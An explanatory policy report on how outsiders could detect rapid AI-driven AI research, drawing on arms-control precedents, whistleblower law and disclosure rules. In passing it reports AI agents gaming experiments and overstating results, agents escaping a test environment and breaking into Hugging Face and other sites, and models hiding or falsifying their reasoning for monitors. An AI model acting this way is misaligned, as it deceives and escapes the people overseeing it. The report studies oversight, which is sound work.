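Takeoff monitors would like to know how much of the research AI already does. Outsiders can test this by giving a public model a research problem. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, to invent a new training technique, then compared the results with a method that human researchers had recently published. Neither model had seen the human method. Each had 3,000 hours of chip time, or eight chips running for about two weeks, and no internet access.

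On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain. But its technique made training much slower, and Owen and Bye put the figure at 15 percent after correcting for this. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

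Newer models did better, but they had probably seen the human method in their training data. GPT-6 Astra got the best score with an unacknowledged partial copy of that method. Even so, the newer models did not match the original result, which suggests that they still had trouble both finding ideas and carrying them out.

This is good evidence that those public models could not replace human researchers in October 2026. But it covers only one problem, and AI could greatly speed up research before it can do a whole project alone. Other tests had similar results. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* based its conclusion on two case studies, and warned that most benchmarks cover only narrow tasks with easily checked results. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met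 the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides the work of an AI company into more than sixty tasks, such as watching a training run for faults, and rates each from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does it with little or no human help). Repeating the ratings every few months could show which parts of the job people still do. But the ratings are outsiders' judgments, and some of the tasks might be unnecessary if AI systems did the research. For example, AI systems may not need memos if they share information in other ways.

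Tests also become less informative as models improve. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that models can complete. By spring 2026, one Anthropic model could handle tasks of at least 16 hours, close to the longest METR could measure without new tests. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure. The test could therefore become uninformative just as a takeoff began.

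### What companies measure inside

AI companies have better evidence and publish some of it. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its software in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would have without AI.

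None of these figures measures the speed of AI progress. Anthropic says that the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, and that the true gain in March was probably somewhat below the staff's estimate. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey as weak evidence because of its small sample, its framing and people's difficulty in judging their own productivity. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the chance of a large acceleration before AI could do all the research.

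Even an accurate productivity figure would be hard to interpret. Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would take about ten times the productivity gain it had observed. Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, disputes this estimate in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* and guesses that speeding up staff about fivefold would be enough. Outsiders could therefore agree on how much AI helps each researcher and still disagree about whether a takeoff had begun.

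In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic has since proposed regularly measuring how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Companies have also begun to publish pre-training loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before further training turns it into an assistant. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released his company's figures in November 2026 and proposed that companies agree not to pass certain levels until they can understand and monitor their models better. Kaplan responded with Anthropic's figures but noted that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. A company could use reinforcement learning to make a model much more capable without changing its published loss.

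METR went further by working inside Anthropic from August to October 2026 for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to a summary by the organisation Globaia, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It attributed about 80 percent of the speedup to AI, with substantial uncertainty, and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. AI mainly helped researchers and could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

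If METR is right, AI research at a leading company sped up in a way that counting the chips used for training could not have revealed. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR listed the important gaps, so its readers at least know what is missing, unlike readers of Britain's 2002 dossier on Iraq.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the cause of the speedup, arguing that a company whose researchers become more productive will also give them more chips for experiments. In Tadepalli's model, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so doubling research labour alone raises the pace by about 46 percent, while doubling both labour and experimental compute doubles it. On this account, AI was responsible for less than half of the acceleration. Research compute is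 physical, but outsiders could see the change only if they knew how the company divides its chips.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous page of short posts begun in 2024, gives a different explanation. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, around the time the company introduced models trained to reason at length, and nobody credited AI research assistants for that. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount in late 2025, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit later. This seems a serious possibility for 2025, when METR also thinks other causes played a large role, but it is less clear that it explains the pace in October 2026.

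The table sorts these indicators by whether outsiders can produce them alone.

| Indicator | Company's cooperation needed? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in public models' benchmark scores | No | Shows a change late and does not explain it |
| Research tests on public models | No | Miss unreleased models and cover few kinds of work |
| Ratings of how far AI automates each research task | No | Depend on outsiders' judgment |
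| Algorithmic efficiency | For accurate figures | Outsiders have to guess the training compute |
| Division of compute between research and customers | For accurate figures | Outside estimates are rough |
| Share of code or research done by AI | Yes | Measures quantity better than value |
| Staff surveys | Yes | People misjudge their own productivity |
| Pre-training loss of unreleased models | Yes | Leaves out reinforcement learning |

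Outsiders can learn the most about models that a company has already released, but they depend on what the company chooses to measure and publish about its current research.

### How late released models reveal progress

Released models eventually reveal a change of pace. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* used an index that combines many benchmarks and found that the best score had grown almost twice as fast over the previous two years as over the two before. It dated the change to April 2024, but its data included a model from November 2025, so the analysis came at least nineteen months after the change. METR's measure of task length showed a smaller acceleration, dated to October 2024. Some delay is unavoidable, because analysts need several new models before they can tell a change of trend from one unusually good release.

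A release can also reveal that methods have improved more than outsiders thought. DeepSeek reported that training DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million hours of chip time. According to Sanderson and colleagues, Meta needed 30.8 million hours on better chips for a Llama model that performed about as well or worse. They note that some people doubt DeepSeek's figure. DeepSeek released the model in December 2024 but had described two of its main methods in papers in January and May of that year. Anyone who read the papers and recognised their importance had at least seven months' notice, which companies that keep their methods secret do not give.

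AI companies can keep their newest models internal for months. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, notes that Kaplan's charts end with three internal models dated August, September and November 2026. Anthropic had released none of them by early December. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. Outsiders who tested only public models were therefore at least three months behind, and they learned this because Anthropic chose to publish the charts.

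A three-month delay matters more as progress accelerates. If algorithms become six times as efficient each year, three months of hidden work conceals an efficiency gain of about 1.6 times. If progress were ten times faster, which Chan and colleagues think is possible, the same three months would conceal a gain of nearly 90 times.

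## What insiders, disclosures and incidents reveal about AI companies

People inside an AI company know what its newest models can do months before anyone outside can test them. Outsiders learn some of this from staff, from what the company publishes or reports, and occasionally from accidents. An AI researcher in California can resign and call a journalist, though they may lose money by doing so, whereas Soviet biologists such as Pasechnik and Alibek had to defect before they could describe Biopreparat.

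### What staff told Axios

In November 2026, more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI described unreleased models far more powerful than the public ones. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely. The sources said the models had been difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

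An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company. Anthropic had already delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow more work on security. In the replies Mills quotes, neither company disputed that it had much stronger models in-house.

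Other evidence supports the staff's account. A mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. Kaplan's charts of Anthropic's internal models also support the staff's account.

The staff's account is much weaker evidence about pace, because readers can't tell from "far more powerful" how large the gap is or whether it is growing. The two dozen people work at two companies and may be repeating the same few internal results, so their reports may not be independent.

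Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. That might protect the public from misuse, but most outside tests depend on released models. Without those models, outsiders would rely even more on staff and on what companies chose to disclose.

### The risks of speaking out

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, put nearly $2 million of equity at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) uses the case to argue for stronger legal protection. In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter complaining that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns.

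Whistleblower law gave them little protection. The United States has no single federal whistleblower law. One federal act protects people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, but it covers only government employees. Private employees are generally protected only if they report particular kinds of wrongdoing. Most state laws cover only reports of illegal acts, and many of the AI risks that worry staff are not illegal.

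Since the start of 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has protected some AI employees who warn about catastrophic risks, which Sayidali and colleagues summarise as more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who is covered. The final text protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents.

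That leaves a gap for takeoff monitoring. Suppose an engineer outside the safety team notices that AI agents now do nearly all the company's research and that the pace of progress has tripled. The company has broken no law, and the engineer may be unable to point to a specific danger. A government would find this information valuable, but the engineer would have little assurance of protection for sharing it.

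The main federal proposal is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025. It would cover current and former employees who report illegal acts or a failure to respond to substantial dangers from AI (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025). According to the National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, an employee who suffered retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor and seek reinstatement and double back pay in federal court. Companies could not make staff sign these rights away.

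In June 2026, LegisLetter's *S. 1792* still listed the bill as being in a Senate committee. That month Grassley and Coons proposed nearly identical protections, which also covered contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues thought the amendment gave the protections their best chance of a vote, but the protections had not become law when they wrote in August.

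Even this bill would probably not have protected the people who spoke to Axios, because it covers reports through internal and external channels but not disclosures to the public. AIWI (2026), an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, wants to add public disclosures, but only where other reporting has failed or would be futile, or where the danger is serious and imminent.

A dispute at OpenAI shows why retaliation is hard to prove. In the autumn of 2026, the company dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Korbak was told he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR. He answered that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI said the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns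 or speaking out".

Outsiders can't tell which account is right because OpenAI gave few details. The three researchers said they feared that how OpenAI handled their dismissals had already discouraged colleagues from speaking freely. If so, outsiders could learn less, whether or not the dismissals were justified.

### What companies must report about internal models

A law can also require the company itself to report. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as an attempt to produce evidence for later policy. The law lets AI companies design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose the evidence behind those practices and gives public bodies the power to check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

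SB 53 explicitly covers models that a company uses only internally. A large developer must publish a framework explaining, among other things, how it manages catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of those risks, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The public does not see these summaries, because the law exempts them from public records requests.

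This gives one government office a regular source of information about unreleased models, which is more than most outsiders have. But the summaries are about catastrophic risk, so a company that doubled its pace of research and judged the risk acceptable could comply with the law without reporting the change.

The law also depends on compute, because it defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Kaplan put most of the Claude models released in 2026 below 10²⁶. If Anthropic counts operations as the law does, SB 53's duties for individual frontier models would not apply to most of those models, although one model above the threshold is enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer. Better algorithms can therefore bring capable models below a disclosure law's threshold, just as they can make data centers too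 small for satellites to find.

The EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models that a company puts on the market, and it exempts research, testing and development before that point. Its preamble also excludes a company's own model if it is used purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model used only to develop the company's next one could arguably fit that description, and takeoff monitors would most want to know about that kind of model.

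The US government relies more on voluntary cooperation. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Because that access is timed to release, the framework would set no date for access to a model that a company only uses internally. In September, major developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes a promise to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) reports that President Trump called the commitments "morally binding". Koch, who helps AI whistleblowers, objects that under a voluntary system each company shares what it wants and hides the rest.

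Lawmakers have begun to address takeoff directly. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, a July bill that would require audits and transparency reports. An updated version in November added catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that autonomously trains a more powerful successor. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that California also proposed independent monitors inside AI companies in November. These monitors could ask how much research AI is doing now, without waiting for a company to decide that the answer counts as a risk. Both the bill and the California plan were still proposals.

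### System cards and other voluntary evidence

The public gets much of its detailed information about AI models from system cards, in which companies describe a new model's abilities, tests and failures. These can include facts that reflect badly on the company. OpenAI acknowledged in its documentation for GPT-6 Astra that the model was harder to monitor, as Koch points out. Scher cites reports from Anthropic and Meta as evidence that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. Companies have little reason to invent such problems, so these admissions are more credible than their claims of success.

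System cards are less useful as an early warning because a company normally publishes one only when it releases the model. If companies stopped releasing their strongest models, they might stop publishing system cards for them too. Companies also choose which tests to run and what to leave out of the card.

Companies sometimes publish evidence without releasing a new model. In November 2026, OpenAI released findings on how AI was speeding up its research, soon after METR's report on the acceleration at Anthropic. Hashim and colleagues describe OpenAI's evidence as similar but less alarming. These publications address the pace of AI-assisted research, but no law requires either company to repeat them, and a company might well stop if the results became commercially or politically awkward.

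### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI disclosed its role only after Hugging Face announced the breach, according to Koch. The models responsible were unreleased, so the accident gave the public information about OpenAI's internal systems that it would not otherwise have had. Like the anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk, the accident affected outsiders, who had their own reasons to investigate and talk.

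Independent investigators gained access much faster than at Sverdlovsk, where they waited thirteen years. Two METR employees and Redwood Research's chief scientist worked at OpenAI for a total of six days (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and METR and Redwood published a 91-page analysis (Fortune, 2026).

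OpenAI originally planned to give the investigators two days of access, then invited them back when the data proved incomplete. According to METR (2026), the broader datasets made the report much more valuable. The investigators wrote that, apart from the redactions noted in the text, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions.

The investigators' access was still limited. Fortune reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, although the published report gives a wider scope, starting on 26 June. The investigators could not run experiments on the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated it. They also had no right of access, so a company that disliked their findings could decline to invite them after the next incident. An IAEA inspector who is refused access can at least report the refusal as a breach.

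Koch lists other incidents that came to light later, in which OpenAI agents attacked a German-language wiki, an Australian Medicare site and US government websites. Koch also writes that OpenAI kept at least one incident quiet for weeks until outside investigators found it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded that the company had not been as fast as it would have liked.

METR has documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, not just OpenAI, according to The Decoder. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's findings. A common log would help outsiders judge whether a rise in reported incidents came from more misbehaviour or more reporting.

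Incidents are an unreliable way to discover a takeoff, because the public mostly hears about those that affect someone outside the company. A software loop that ran smoothly on a company's own computers would leave no victim to report it. Even a dramatic break-in shows only what a model could do on one occasion, so outsiders would need a series of comparable incidents to estimate how fast its abilities were growing.

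### Insiders as evidence of a secret project

The companies discussed so far are known and, to some degree, cooperative. Scher considers a harder problem, in which an international agreement bans some AI research and governments want to know whether anyone is doing it secretly. He describes 28 possible mechanisms and informally ranks them within four groups, weighing their benefits against drawbacks such as lost privacy.

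| Target | Number of mechanisms | Highest priority | Does it need the developer's cooperation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers | No |
| Organisations that declare their work | 12 | AI review of their code | Yes |
| Declared chips | 5 | Checks for new methods in training runs | Yes |
| Spread of AI systems and knowledge | 3 | Preventing the development of AI that can do AI research | Yes |

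Scher concludes that whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would likely be the most effective ways to find secret projects. Both are well established and need little new technology. He suggests anonymous reporting channels, asylum for whistleblowers and their families, and payments modelled on an American programme for reporting financial misconduct. That programme gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

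The other methods for finding secret projects look weaker or need more political agreement. Inspectors could search a suspected site at short notice, but members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have had a similar right for decades and never used it. Polygraphs are unreliable, though Scher thinks even a weak signal could prompt further investigation. For declared organisations, he suggests asking several employees from different divisions to certify that no banned research is happening. This would be cheap, but a highly competent violator could defeat it.

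Scher based his ranking on judgment rather than measurement, and he doesn't estimate how often a whistleblower would come forward. The history of weapons programs gives his conclusion some support, since people supplied key information about Tarmiya, Natanz and Biopreparat, but such sources can take a long time to appear.

Concerns about safety may make it easier to recruit people inside a foreign AI project. Mulligan (2026), in *Espionage in Our AI Future*, observes that many potential sources are conflicted about their work because of the dangers AI may pose. Mulligan, a former CIA officer now at the research organisation RAND, thinks some would respond to an appeal about safety where an appeal to national rivalry would fail. Intelligence officers would need basic training in AI, or they might hear something important and not recognise it.

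AI makes it harder to meet human sources secretly and to check what they say. Security services can use it to search camera and phone records for signs that an officer has met a source. A fabricator can use it to produce a convincing career history, internal documents and a steady supply of plausible reports. Governments would therefore have more reason than they had with Curveball to seek independent evidence before acting on one person's story.

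### When fewer people do the research

Scher estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance the most capable AI systems today, few enough for a government to identify many of them and notice if a group disappeared from public work. A secret project currently needs both these people and compute, but he writes that it will need only compute once AI can do the research.

An automated project could do without most employees, leaving fewer people who might resign, leak or defect. The Soviet virus institute Vector hid its purpose from nearly all its staff, but it still had to employ them, and many could notice something odd. With only a few people informed, the managers of an automated project could also trace a leak more easily, which would discourage anyone from talking.

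Some people would remain, because someone has to set the project's goals, pay for it and maintain the data center. One well-placed person can reveal a great deal, as Alibek did. The loss would be greatest among ordinary researchers, who see the daily work and can compare it with what their employer says in public.

Scher also points out that automating research has an advantage for monitors. Close surveillance of human researchers' devices, conversations and movements raises serious concerns about privacy and civil liberties, but monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections. Inspectors could run automated checks on everything an AI system doing research reads and writes, and report only signs of forbidden work so that trade secrets stayed private. AI agents also leave transcripts, so investigators could study thousands of pages written by the agents in the Hugging Face incident.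 Human conspirators might have spoken in person and left no record.

But inspectors can do this only on computers they can access. Running AI takes relatively few chips, so a secret data center could escape the checks. AI systems might also disguise what they are doing. Researchers told Mills that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

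Another problem is that there is too much text for people to read. The Hugging Face investigators relied heavily on OpenAI's own models to analyse the transcripts, and one of these models failed to make clear that an agent's conduct had been malicious and deceptive. Monitoring AI researchers could therefore partly make up for the loss of human witnesses at a company that admits inspectors, provided the inspectors have monitoring systems they can trust. It would not help expose a secret project that keeps inspectors out.

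## Arguments and models: where the comparison holds and where it fails

The table matches six AI activities with the weapons work they most resemble from outside.

| AI activity | Closest weapons counterpart | Visibility from outside | Evidence that has revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building data centers | Building a gaseous diffusion plant | High above about 10 megawatts, low for small sites | Satellite images, permits, company announcements |
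| Making chips | Producing fissile material | Good for totals, poor for where the chips end up | Company accounts, customs records, journalism |
| Large training runs | Operating a known enrichment plant | Outsiders can tell that computers are running, but not what for | Released models, company disclosures |
| Small experiments | Laboratory work on weapon designs or microbes | Almost none | Published papers |
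| Automated research on existing hardware | Weapons research inside a civilian institute, as at Biopreparat | Almost none without the company's help | METR's work inside Anthropic, company surveys and statistics |
| Internal use of unreleased models | Finished weapons that a state keeps secret, as South Africa did | Low, unless something goes wrong | Staff who talked to Axios, Anthropic's charts, the break-in at Hugging Face |

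Data centers and chips resemble the industrial side of a nuclear program, and outsiders can see a good deal of both. Outsiders have learned about the rest of AI development mainly from companies and their staff, much as they learned about Biopreparat from defectors. But activities that look alike from outside can still differ in ways that affect monitoring.

### Why some technologies are harder to monitor

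Nearly every technology has both civilian and military uses, so dual use alone cannot explain why states let inspectors into nuclear plants but never agreed to ban anti-satellite weapons. Vaynman and Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), attribute the difference to two properties of a technology, distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a military use from a civilian one. It depends on what the technology looks like, how states develop and deploy it, and how quickly they could convert it between uses. Integration is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors have to look more closely when the uses are hard to tell apart, and a close look is more dangerous for the state when the technology is widely used, because inspectors will see other things the state wants to hide.

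| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Few obstacles to agreement (long-range missiles since 1970) | States rely on their own intelligence or restrict inspections (warships, aircraft) |
| **Military use hard to recognise** | Intrusive inspections are necessary, and states can accept them (nuclear technology) | The "dead zone", where agreements mostly fail (cyber weapons, modern drones, satellites since 1970) |

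Vaynman and Volpe tested the theory on 24 weapon technologies. The only agreement they found in the dead zone was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. Nuclear technology falls outside the dead zone because it has so few uses. In 1967 West German officials worried that inspectors would steal industrial secrets from their nuclear plants, but they did not worry about their wider defences.

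A technology can also move from one group to another. In 1962, American intelligence reported that the Soviet space program used the same boosters and launch facilities as the Soviet missile force. The United States therefore wanted to inspect both before agreeing to a missile freeze, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the military missiles were in hardened silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known sites. American negotiators stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits. Spacecraft, however, became harder to distinguish from weapons, because a craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. In 1978 talks on banning anti-satellite weapons, the Soviet Union wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle.

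Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone. They expect any sign of military use to lie deep in a system's code, and AI to spread so widely that opening the code would expose many other secrets. They suggest regulating how states use AI instead of what AI they possess, though they concede that governments could then respond only after the damage was done. Such a rule would give a takeoff monitor no warning.

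Their pessimism may not fully apply to takeoff. They studied weapons and the platforms that carry them, but not components such as microprocessors, so their view of AI is an extrapolation. They also ask whether a use is military, whereas a takeoff monitor needs to know whether chips are doing research or serving customers. Governments could make this easier to determine by requiring companies to do research and serve customers in separate buildings, much as missile silos made Soviet rockets easier to tell apart.

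### Inspections that reveal too much

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that an agreement needs enough monitoring to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side gains a military advantage and prefers to use it. If deterring cheating requires more monitoring than the inspected state can safely allow, no agreement is possible.

Their model has one state that might arm and a rival that watches it. In each period, a secret attempt to arm succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the rival still detects the attempt with probability τ. Leaving out the discounting of future gains, the state has no reason to cheat if

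[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

Here *S* is the value the agreement creates by avoiding war or an arms race, *G* is what the state gains from new weapons compared with being caught and punished, and *k* is the cost of trying. The left side is what a cheating state can expect to lose when the agreement collapses, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *S* is 10, *G* is 40 and *k* is 1. If a secret attempt has a 10 percent chance of success in each period, the rival needs at least a 22 percent chance of detecting it. If the chance of success is 20 percent, the rival needs at least a 63 percent chance of detecting it. An AI project that could succeed quickly would therefore need much closer monitoring than a slow weapons program with the same payoff.

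Coe and Vaynman use nuclear weapons to show how the danger of inspections varies. Verifying a ban on producing fissile material requires visits to a few large plants, but verifying a ban on weaponization could require visits to many military bases, where inspectors would see much else. They also use this danger to explain part of the Iraqi false alarm. Even after suspending its programs, Iraq obstructed inspectors because it expected the United States to use what they learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. American analysts took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq had weapons.

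The model also implies that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, an agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. Much of the disagreement over verifying AI treaties is about whether engineers can build an inspection system close to that.

### Where the comparison breaks

Physics sets a minimum amount of fissile material for a bomb, but the compute needed for a given AI capability keeps falling. If it fell sixfold a year, a training run that takes 100,000 H100s today would take about 460 in three years, few enough to fit in an ordinary-looking building. Centrifuges also made enrichment plants smaller, but the plants still had to produce the same uranium, which inspectors could measure. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to a proposed agreement between the United States and China, concedes that agreements without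 trust will become impossible once a dangerous AI can be trained on academic-grade hardware.

One reply is that better algorithms also help whoever has the most chips, so a small hidden project would stay behind. Combining scattered chips is also hard. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the largest successful decentralised training run reached only about 0.1 percent of the scale of a leading model. This is a good reply to the worry that a hidden project will take the lead, but a much weaker one to the worry that anyone at all will reach some dangerous level of capability, because a project could do that while still behind the leaders.

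Software is also easy to copy. Inspectors can detect the theft of uranium by weighing what remains. This method, called material accounting, has no counterpart for models or algorithms, because copying them leaves the original intact, although it might work for chips. Biology offers a closer precedent, since a tiny sample of microbes can grow into a new culture.

The usual answer to the worry that models can be copied is that a copy still needs chips to run on, which nobody can copy. A data center can also limit its outgoing bandwidth so severely that sending out a large model would take decades, though this doesn't stop a researcher from leaving with a good idea.

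AI monitors also lack a declared baseline. North Korea was caught because it had given the IAEA a specific account of its plutonium. AI companies have made no comparable declaration of their research, most of which is lawful and commercial, so a company that triples its pace does not contradict anything it has declared. But nuclear baselines did not exist until states agreed to them. Baker points out that nearly all states now disclose the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of nuclear weapon bases. Until similar baselines exist for AI, outsiders can compare a company with its own past, as METR did at Anthropic, but only as long as the company gives them access.

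AI is easier to monitor than secret weapons programs were because companies sell it. States did not sell early versions of their secret bombs to the public, but AI companies need revenue, and every model they release lets outsiders test what the company could do some months earlier. However, AI may change AI research before it changes other work. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, complains in an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that AI companies are automating their own jobs before everyone else's. A company could also keep its best models internal if they became more valuable for research than for sale.

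The difference in speed may matter most. Outsiders missed Iraq's enrichment work for nine years and misunderstood Biopreparat for about fifteen, but they still had time to act when they learned more. Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. If a delay of months matters, monitors cannot count on a second chance after a failure, or on having six years for reform, as there were after the discoveries in Iraq.

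A fast change is at least easier to recognise than a slow one. Analysts may need many new models to tell that progress has doubled in speed, but one or two could be enough if it has become ten times faster. A covert project with few chips would also probably move slowly. Neither point helps with a leading company that has plenty of chips and stops releasing models, so in that case the higher speed only makes monitoring harder.

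Kokotajlo adds a difference that favours monitoring. A country's nuclear weapons are very unlikely to accidentally explode on its own soil, and a president could hardly use them to become a dictator. But he thinks AI could turn on its developers or help a leader seize power. If many people inside an AI project share those fears, they have a personal reason to want outsiders to know about it, and a more direct one than most Soviet weapons scientists had.

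### Which takeoff would show in time?

Outsiders would probably detect a whole-technology loop in time, because they already track much of the construction and chip production it would need. Images of Huawei's Horinger campus could have given about twenty months' notice before its first building began operating. Monitors would see growth above the usual trend and then have to find out why. They would have time if the loop started as gradually as Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill expect.

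Observers are much less likely to detect a software loop in time. Suppose a company fully automates its research in January 2028. On the central estimates that Chan and colleagues cite, progress would be about ten times faster than today by the middle of 2029 if nothing else slowed it down. The table shows when different observers might find out, based on delays in recent experience.

| Source of evidence | Delay in a recent case | When it might reveal the change |
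|---|---|---|
| Research staff | Almost none | January 2028, if they talk |
| Independent evaluators inside the company | METR's study took about three months | Spring 2028, if the company invites them |
| Tests of a newly released model | At least three months | Spring 2028 or later, if the company releases one |
| Trends in the scores of released models | At least nineteen months | August 2029 |

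The last delay is probably too pessimistic, because the 2024 acceleration was far smaller than the one imagined here. Even so, the sources that need no help from insiders are the slowest, and they depend on the company continuing to release models. The table omits satellite images because a software loop could run without changing anything visible in them.

The two loops may also overlap, since a company in a software loop would have good reason to buy more chips for its research. Outsiders might notice the purchases, but not whether the company had moved existing chips from serving customers to research. A takeoff that began in software might therefore become visible only after much of the acceleration had happened.

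One partial remedy is to require companies to use 80 percent of their compute for customers and 20 percent for research, as Kokotajlo suggests. This would limit the hardware available to a software loop and give monitors a definite split to check, but they would need access to company records or chips to do so.

### Can states verify an AI agreement?

Baker envisions an agreement that would check large training runs partly through mechanisms built into the chips. He expects companies and governments to object that inspections would expose secrets, cost too much and lack legal precedent. For each objection, he looks for a nuclear inspection system that overcame a problem at least as bad. By his rough calculation, inspecting AI data centers would cost about the same as nuclear safeguards or less, even counting the interruptions.

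Baker also finds that the strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones. Safeguards covered only research reactors before they covered all of a state's nuclear facilities. The superpowers inspected intermediate-range missiles before they inspected the more important long-range ones. He therefore wants governments to start with a limited system they can expand quickly, and to develop ways of checking a chip without exposing the data on it. These steps are sensible, but they would not reveal small experiments. Baker recognised in 2023 that states cared less about AI security than about nuclear weapons, and so might accept less inconvenience for it.

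Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), reach a similar conclusion from more pessimistic assumptions. They suppose that companies can spread training over many small data centers with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms improve rapidly, and that spies and soldiers use AI for secret work that a treaty might have to cover. Even so, they think states, which can't verify rules on data center computations today, could do so after about five years of serious effort. Their scheme would put single-purpose verification devices in data centers. The countries would also build a jointly checked data center that could examine sensitive records without showing them to anyone.

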